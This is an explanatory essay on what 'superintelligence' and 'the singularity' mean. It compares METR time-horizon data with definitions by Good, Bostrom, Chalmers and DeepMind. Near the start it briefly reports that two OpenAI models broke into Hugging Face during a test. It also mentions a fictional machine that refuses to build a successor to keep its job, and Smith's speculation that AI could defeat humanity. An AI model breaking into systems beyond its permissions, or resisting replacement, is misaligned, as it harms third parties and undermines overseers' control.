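# Artificial superintelligence and the technological singularity: definitions, thresholds, and why a bounded cyber operation does not reach them

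## Generality, level, speed and autonomy: four properties that are easily confused

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The technological singularity is a supposed break in history that machine intelligence would cause. Writers disagree about whether this break is a rate of growth, a limit to what people can predict, or a process in which machines improve themselves. Both ideas go back to the twentieth century. Their exact wording mattered little while no machine came near either of them, but in 2026 the heads of large AI companies began to use the words in the present tense.

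On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Four days later the podcast *Relentless* published an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent AI advances that mentioned the break-in, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Musk had already said something similar in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, and Altman had come close to saying so in a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity".

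Altman was answering a question about what drives the heads of technology companies, and he saw no single defining moment in the progress of AI, according to The Indian Express in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. His remark therefore had less to do with the break-in than its timing suggests. Journalists defined "singularity" differently. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took the claim to mean that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of AI that surpasses humans. IBTimes UK required both, at a pace beyond prediction or control. One of these conditions could hold without the other, and Altman did not say which he meant. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told an audience in May that they were standing in the foothills of the singularity. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI CEO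 Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, points out that neither executive named a threshold for deciding whether it has arrived.

People tend to confuse four properties when they talk about intelligence: generality, level, speed and autonomy. We have to separate them before we can say when the terms "superintelligence" and "singularity" apply.

### Four properties, four machines

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do. Level is how well it does them. A claim about level is incomplete without a point of comparison, such as an average adult, a working professional, the best person alive, or a large team of experts. Speed is how long the system takes. Autonomy is how long and how freely it acts without human direction.

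In people, generality, level, speed and autonomy tend to occur together. Someone who does one intellectual job well can usually learn another, works at roughly the same pace as colleagues, and can work unsupervised for a while. An employer therefore learns a good deal from hearing that someone is "clever". A machine, however, can rate highly on one of these properties and poorly on the others.

A chess program plays better than any human but can do nothing else, so it is a narrow superhuman system, with a very high level and almost no generality. A thermostat can run a house's heating for years without anyone's attention, which makes it almost fully autonomous within that job, but a child with a thermometer could do the same work. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers before a person has finished reading them, yet a patient pupil could carry out each step on paper, and the calculator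 does nothing until somebody presses a key. A capable chatbot can translate a letter, explain a proof and draft a contract, sometimes as well as a trained professional, but it also does nothing until somebody types.

Strong performance on one of these properties is weak evidence about the others. A break-in that a system carries out without human direction is evidence of autonomy and of a high level of skill in one field, but it gives almost no indication of whether the same system is also good at medicine, diplomacy or physics.

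### Models, weights and agents

A chatbot and a system that breaks into a network may use the same model. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed method for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in text and produces the next fragment of text, then repeats the process. During training, developers give the model huge amounts of text and graded exercises, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

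Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model can keep notes and read them back, and good notes help, but they leave the weights as they were. Doing something astonishing therefore does not make it a more capable model. The self-improvement that ABC News took Altman to be claiming would need a further step, in which AI systems do research and engineering that goes into a better system.

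An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it combines a model with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the interaction. The model proposes a step, such as running a command, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

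This division of labour explains much of why the four properties can vary separately in AI systems. Autonomy depends heavily on the scaffold and on what its operators permit, so the same weights can run a chatbot that waits for prompts or an agent that works through the night. Speed depends heavily on the hardware and the setup, and METR does not publish exact completion times because they vary so much with both. Generality and level come mainly from the weights, though tools also contribute. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that code interpreters, verification and similar additions probably account for a lot of the recent advance.

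Artificial general intelligence (AGI) combines generality and level. The term usually means a system that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, although authors set different thresholds. The definition does not require speed or autonomy, and an AGI could in principle do nothing until someone asked it a question. Superintelligence means the same breadth at a higher level of ability.

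### The time horizon

The best-known attempt to put a number on what agents can do is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. For most of them it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An agent then makes six attempts at each one. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

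P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the probability is 80%, and it is always shorter than h.

A success rate of half is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

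The rise has been steep. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The table gives figures for three recent models with their 95% confidence intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these from METR's data file in October 2026.

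| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% figure doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% figure hardly changed. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very wide, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and a test cannot set an upper limit on a model that solves nearly all of it. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), which introduced this version in January.

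On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Marcus gives the model's horizon as 16 hours. Given the notice, that figure is better read as the limit of what the task suite can reliably measure than as a measurement of the model.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure, but second-hand. It cites the news site The Information for the statement that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.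 If the work week is a 50% horizon, its roughly 40 hours are still within the interval METR had already given for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single horizon on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Some corrections also push the horizons in opposite directions. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, while METR (2026) estimates that allowing for noise in task lengths might lower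 the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

### What a long horizon leaves open

Of the four properties, the time horizon measures level: it expresses how difficult a task is by how long a human would take to do it. METR rejects the reading that a horizon of "16 hours" means an agent can work alone for that long. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

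A larger volume of work does not make a task longer either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. In METR's sense, a long task is one whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones revealed, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes another fault. An operation can therefore involve many agents and actions and still consist of fairly short tasks.

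The horizon measure is weakest on generality, as METR acknowledges. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks requiring a model to use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times lower. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Marcus argues more sharply that the chart covers software, "Not general intelligence", and that a sixteen-hour horizon is no evidence that a model can do most of what people do in sixteen hours. METR's view is nearly the same. It calls AI systems' abilities jagged, far better than people's at some tasks and far worse at others, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

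The jaggedness appears even within AI research, the field closest to the developers' own skills. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, inside the company, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the same agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

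Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such workplace data with the benchmark. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long its testers take, and they are new to each task, as a new hire would be. Naam notes that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of their time. Even with the full tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long for real work.

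A high rank on a broad index does not mean that a model can do an employee's work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. Two of the six topped Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

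## What superintelligence means

Definitions of superintelligence differ on how far a system must surpass human ability and whose ability counts. The best-known ones appeared between 1965 and 2014, and small differences in their wording determine whether some real systems qualify.

### The original definitions

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), but he gave no definition there. His wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, later supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this means the machine must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy,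 and a machine that one person can match at even one intellectual activity does not qualify.

Good gave no test for ultraintelligence, but he considered what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and thought the machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He also thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected ultraintelligence to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

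In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" is looser than Good's "all", but the named fields exclude a machine that excels only at calculation or formal reasoning.

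*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is far beyond that. The paper suggests that AI++ should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A machine slightly more intelligent than any living person is therefore AI+, not superintelligence. Chalmers fixed the human baseline at current standards so that people with brain implants would not raise it.

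Under the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes on the book). Most later discussions start from this wording.

### Bostrom's definition, phrase by phrase

"Greatly exceeds" excludes a machine that only equals people or narrowly beats them. Bostrom gives no unit for the margin, and supplying one is hard because the threshold depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers's mouse comparison illustrates the problem. If a test gives a mouse 1 point and the cleverest human 100, the gap is 99 points, so a machine needs 199 to be as far above the human. If the testers instead report the base-10 logarithm of the same scores, the mouse gets 0, the human gets 2, and the machine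 needs 4, which corresponds to 10,000 points on the original test, about 50 times the first threshold. Chalmers accepts that if his argument for superintelligence works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version. He falls back on measures that agree well enough with intuition.

"Cognitive performance" excludes physical strength, wealth and political power, and it concerns results, whatever mechanism produces them. *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that even the simpler phrase "human-level" is ambiguous about cost. It can mean that a machine does the work as well as a person at any cost, or that it does so for what a person would cost. Machines could replace almost everyone in the economy because they are cheap, even if they often do the work less well. In that case, mass replacement of workers would not be evidence of superintelligence.

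A fair comparison between humans and a machine also has to specify what help each side gets. A mathematician with a library and a computer outperforms the same mathematician with a pencil. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, observe that better technology keeps raising what humans can do. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To avoid this problem, the report fixes the humans' technology at a past date. A column on the South African technology site ITWeb raises the same difficulty about the machine, whose intelligence might lie in the model alone or in the whole arrangement of data centres, software and people who correct its errors.

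The word "humans" is the vaguest part of the definition, because it could mean the median person, the best individual in each field, or an organised group. The median person is a low standard in most specialised fields, since he or she cannot read an X-ray, draft a contract or prove a theorem. The best individual in each field is a far higher standard, and a chatbot that looks brilliant beside the median person may lead in a few fields and trail in many. An organised group is a higher standard still. No single person could design an airliner, so a machine could be better than every living engineer and still accomplish less than an aircraft manufacturer.

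Bostrom narrows the choice in another passage of his book, which Wilks quotes, by comparing superintelligence with the "best current human minds", though he concedes that this is still vague. This rules out the median person as the standard but does not include groups. Genewein and colleagues include them by requiring a system to outperform large collectives of human experts. By this they mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team.

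| Definition | Humans in the comparison | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Every individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Any |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Far greater, such as the gap from mouse to human |
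| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans"; elsewhere the best current minds | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large collectives of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Clearly above |

The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes chess programs and all other narrow superhuman systems. "Virtually" allows exceptions, but Bostrom's definition does not specify how many or list the domains. "Of interest" excludes skills nobody cares about but leaves open whose interest counts. An economist might list the tasks people pay for, while a parent would add comforting a frightened child, which few benchmarks test.

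### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

One of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Chalmers would not count this as superintelligence, because he treats intelligence as independent of speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance, across many very general domains, must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Such systems include companies, universities and the scientific community as a whole, so no existing human organisation qualifies.

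*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on the relevant chapter, explains that a collective superintelligence does best at work that divides into parts its members can complete in parallel. Adding members is one way to improve it. This form matters for AI because developers can copy a model, and many copies could in principle form a collective superintelligence even if no single copy were above human level. Copies help less where each step depends on the one before, and copies with identical weights are likely to have the same weaknesses.

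The members of a collective superintelligence can also be more or less closely integrated. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom considers whether the internet might come to house a single unified intellect, rather than serve only as the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence". He also cautions that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily wiser or better off.

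EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the remaining form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A chimpanzee given a thousand times as long to think would still not follow a legal argument, because it lacks the necessary abilities. To Bostrom, the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands suggest that the human advantage over other animals owes much to the individual brain, and not only to membership of a huge society. A quality superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence roughly as humans exceed other animals. It might have talents that people lack altogether, comparable to the human talent for interpreting a visual scene at a glance.

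Quality reduces to speed in principle, but the distinction still matters to any human who has a limited life and wants to understand the answer. A person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and so compute anything a machine can. At one step a second, however, a program of a trillion steps would take more than 31,000 years, and the person could finish without understanding the result. Differences in quality are still hard to test for, because nobody can write an exam for talents that no human has.

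### What the definition does not require

Bostrom's definition does not mention consciousness, and his 1998 paper explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences. Good left open whether a machine could feel pain. For his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner mental life.

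A superintelligence also does not need autonomy or goals of its own. A machine that answered every question better than any human expert, and did nothing between questions, would satisfy Bostrom's definition.

A superintelligence does not need a body. Bostrom's 1998 list of possible forms includes a digital computer, a group of networked computers and cultured brain tissue. Cooking and carpentry involve planning, which is cognitive, but a machine does not have to do the physical work to qualify as superintelligent.

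Self-improvement is a possible consequence of superintelligence, not part of its definition. A system better than people in virtually all domains would presumably be better at designing AI, but it might never do so. Good recalls a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Chalmers points out that, in principle, a system well below human level overall could also be able to improve itself. An AI's help in building its successor is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it is superintelligent.

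### Hard cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which no biologist can do by thought alone, but it does nothing else. It therefore clearly fails a definition of superintelligence that requires breadth. Genewein and colleagues rule it out for that reason, along with AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go.

A large corporation is harder to classify than AlphaFold because it has the breadth that AlphaFold lacks. *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives two examples of work no individual could do: designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But both jobs can be divided into pieces that individual people can handle. Adding staff helps much less with problems that cannot be divided, and it cannot speed up a long chain of thought. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence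 because a company is not an intellect and because a single person does far better than a company in many fields. He gave the example that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The argument that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not intellects now looks weaker. Bostrom's later category of collective superintelligence includes systems made of many minds, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. The better reason to exclude a corporation is that it performs worse than individuals in some domains and does not greatly exceed what organised humans can do, since it is itself a group of organised humans.

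A third case comes from recent mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Suppose that such a system failed at ordinary tasks, such as booking a journey through unfamiliar websites or noticing that a customer was upset. Even if every proof were beyond any living mathematician, the batch would show very high ability in only one domain, however many manuscripts it contained. The system would be an extreme case of jagged ability. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. A system can therefore produce superhuman results without yet being an AGI.

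Suppose a system performed at the level of a human expert in every field, and no higher. No person has ever done that. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Whether it counts as superintelligence depends on whom it is compared with. It would greatly exceed any one person across the range of fields, but it would only equal the best person in each field, and a well-organised group of those experts could probably do the same work.

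The last case is a system that beats the best humans in 95% of domains. Whether that counts as "virtually all" depends on how the list divides the domains. Suppose there are 20 domains and the system fails only in social skill. Splitting social skill into negotiating, teaching, consoling, persuading and leading lowers the same system's score to 19 out of 24, or 79%. Leaving social skill whole and splitting mathematics into 21 branches instead raises the score to 39 out of 40, or 97.5%.

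The missing 5% can also matter more than its share suggests. A project that drew on ten of the original 20 domains, picked at random, would need the missing one half the time, and people would then have to do that part of the work. Calling the machine a superintelligence seems reasonable if the missing domain is wine tasting, but is much harder to defend if it is learning from experience, which most long projects depend on. A percentage is informative only with a list of the domains and the failures.

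### Noah Smith's argument that superintelligence is already here

In March 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI had already crossed the threshold of superintelligence. A century ago, he writes, the word "intelligence" would have covered quick calculation and a good memory. Once computers surpassed people at both, people stopped counting those abilities as intelligence and kept the word for what machines could not do, such as language and pattern recognition. Now AI systems can do those things too, at roughly human level, while keeping the computer's memory and speed.

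Smith accepts that AI is jagged but argues that humans are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and do better at game theory, and his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent. AI can also do mental work that no human can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes or being an expert in every subject at once, and it does not tire. He also argues that a species does not need to be best at everything to take control of a planet, since humans did so with worse short-term memories than chimpanzees.

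The historical premise is largely right, but it supports Smith's conclusion less than it seems to. Bostrom's definition includes memory and calculation among its domains. A calculator fails it because its abilities are too narrow, and would have failed it in 1950 for the same reason. Smith's own description of today's systems also counts against his conclusion. If their language, pattern recognition and conceptual analysis are "roughly human-level", then they do not greatly exceed human performance in those areas, and a large share of the domains of interest depends on those abilities.

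The comparison with animals shows that a mind can have a few gaps and still qualify as superintelligent, as the word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition allows, but that the gaps must be small. Humans would pass Bostrom's test relative to chimpanzees because they greatly exceed them in almost every domain that either species might care about. One of Smith's two animals hears better than humans, but hearing is closer to perception than to thought. Current AI systems do not pass the test relative to humans because their gaps are wider and more central to ordinary work. These gaps include using a computer by sight, where METR found far shorter time horizons than in software, and the everyday office work on which Epoch AI tried its six models.

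Smith has a stronger case with the tasks that no human can do. Rapid reading on that scale is a real superhuman ability, and it comes from combining human-level language with a computer's speed and memory, as he says. But the comparison depends on which humans are chosen. No individual has read the whole of biology, but biologists together have, and they have also run the experiments. A system that was "expert in all of them at once" without qualification would be the kind that Genewein and colleagues place between AGI and ASI, so Smith would have a respectable case under a lower threshold. The evidence does not support the unqualified claim. Even in software, where AI is supposed to be strong, OpenAI's agents working alone failed most of the company's tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

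Smith's scientific evidence is similarly mixed. About 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures had been listed as solved with help from AI tools since the previous October. According to an account Smith quotes, most of that help was improved literature search, but in at least two cases a model built an original, valid proof with little human input. AI's mathematical record has become much stronger since he wrote, but that is progress in only one ability.

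The premise about control of the planet concerns what a system can bring about, whereas superintelligence concerns what it can think. Smith bets that AI could already defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of its own production chain. Robots and factories are not cognitive abilities, so their absence does not count against superintelligence. Long-term memory is a cognitive ability, and by listing it as missing he concedes a gap in a central domain. He is right, though, that a system could be dangerous without exceeding people at everything, and so without being superintelligent.

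Smith also raises the possibility that humans are already close to the theoretical maximum in some abilities, such as judging from sparse evidence. He suspects that no machine will ever be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film. Noughts and crosses has an undisputed ceiling of this kind, since a competent adult never loses and no machine can do much better. If many domains of interest have such ceilings, nothing could ever satisfy Bostrom's definition as written. A sensible repair would require a large margin over humans only where one is possible, and performance at the ceiling elsewhere. Current systems would still not qualify, because they perform worse than people in domains where people are plainly not at any ceiling.

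Smith's claim is defensible under a looser definition of superintelligence as broad competence together with some abilities far beyond any human's. That definition sets a different threshold from the one Good, Bostrom and Chalmers described.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Some critics think attempts to define superintelligence are mistaken because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Qualia Computing's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2016) calls intelligence a "folk concept". It contrasts the theory of cognitive abilities that dominates IQ testing with Howard Gardner's separate intelligences, such as spatial, linguistic, musical and interpersonal intelligence. It dismisses *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from test scores, as a statistical artefact of culture-bound tests. The ITWeb column warns that the word "superintelligence"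 "risks collapsing distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* regards Bostrom's treatment of the nature of intelligence as the biggest problem in his argument.

This is a serious objection to Chalmers's grades. "More intelligent than the most intelligent human" requires an overall ranking of intelligence, and the comparison with a mouse also requires distances on that ranking. Chalmers acknowledges the assumption and shows how to avoid it by replacing intelligence with specific capacities that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability or a particular kind of reasoning.

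Bostrom's 2014 definition depends much less on how domains are weighted, because it compares performance domain by domain. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete under any points table. The table matters only when each athlete wins some events. Similarly, a machine far ahead of people in virtually every domain exceeds them however anyone weighs mathematics against diplomacy. The assessor must rank performances within each domain but doesn't need to combine scores across domains.

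Avoiding a single scale has two drawbacks. First, many comparisons have no answer. A system that is above human level at some tasks and below it at others is neither above nor below human level overall, and ranking it would require deciding how much each task counts. Second, testing takes more work. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short examination predicts a good deal about their other abilities. Chalmers warns that these correlations need not hold among machines. A model's physics score may therefore indicate little about its judgment in a dispute between colleagues, so an assessor has to test both.

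There is a formal points table for anyone who wants one. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors, proposed in 2007. It rates an agent π by its results across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such task μ. V is the agent's expected reward in the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. The score places all agents on one continuum, from the simplest program to a theoretical maximum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. Because it is a weighted average, an agent could score highly and still be below human level in many of the domains people care about. Such an agent would not meet Bostrom's definition.

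## How far above human ability the threshold lies

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to "greatly exceed" human performance but does not quantify the margin. Researchers have tried to quantify it with a mathematical score for any possible agent, percentiles of human performance, an imaginary workforce of experts, and a statistical test. These thresholds differ so much that a machine could pass one and fail the others.

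### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed that definition mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's model, each time an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a more intelligent player will notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so an agent's expected total, V, also lies between 0 and 1.

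The score is the weighted sum of V from the previous section. An environment of complexity K, the length in bits of its shortest description, has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. If only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 5, the score would be:

Υ = 2^(−3) × V₁ + 2^(−5) × V₂

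The table gives the scores of three agents. In the last column, the two environments have swapped complexities.

| Agent | V₁ | V₂ | Score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the second environment | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Specialist in the first environment | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The generalist scores higher than the agent that specializes in the more complex environment, as Legg and Hutter wanted. They expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, to score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would rank above it. But the generalist scores lower than the agent that specializes in the simpler environment, so how much the score rewards breadth depends on the weights.

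Those weights fall very quickly as complexity rises, so an environment of complexity 100 has a weight of about one in 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score therefore depends almost entirely on environments no more complex than that, even though almost all environments are more complex. A program that described a hospital or a court would surely need far more than 100 bits, so competence there would add almost nothing to the score.

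Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is a good one for superintelligence, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and someone can accept it while caring more about how a machine performs in a complicated world than in a simple one.

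The complexity term K makes an exact calculation impossible. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer to the true value but cannot calculate it exactly. A practical test would have to sample environments, so its result would depend partly on the sample.

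The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies with the language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine can alter each complexity by only a limited number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. The last column of the table gives an example in which a second reference machine has a built-in instruction that makes the second environment the easier one to describe. The complexities swap, and the ranking of the agents reverses even though the agents are the same.

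*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that rankings can change in this way but predicts that the effect will be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

A more basic problem with using the score as a threshold is that nobody knows what a human would get. According to *Universal Intelligence*, people should do well in very simple environments but might not do especially well in complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in handling signals from the human senses. Without a human score, nobody can say how far above it a machine is. The theory does provide a ceiling, a hypothetical agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score but which no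 computer could run. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum and define superintelligence separately. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest. Someone would then have to list those tasks, as with Bostrom's "domains of interest".

### Levels of AGI

Percentiles of human performance are less elegant than program lengths, but people can measure them. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems into a grid by performance and generality.

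| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online piecework done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
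| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023; would be ASI |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares a machine only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023, for example, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks.

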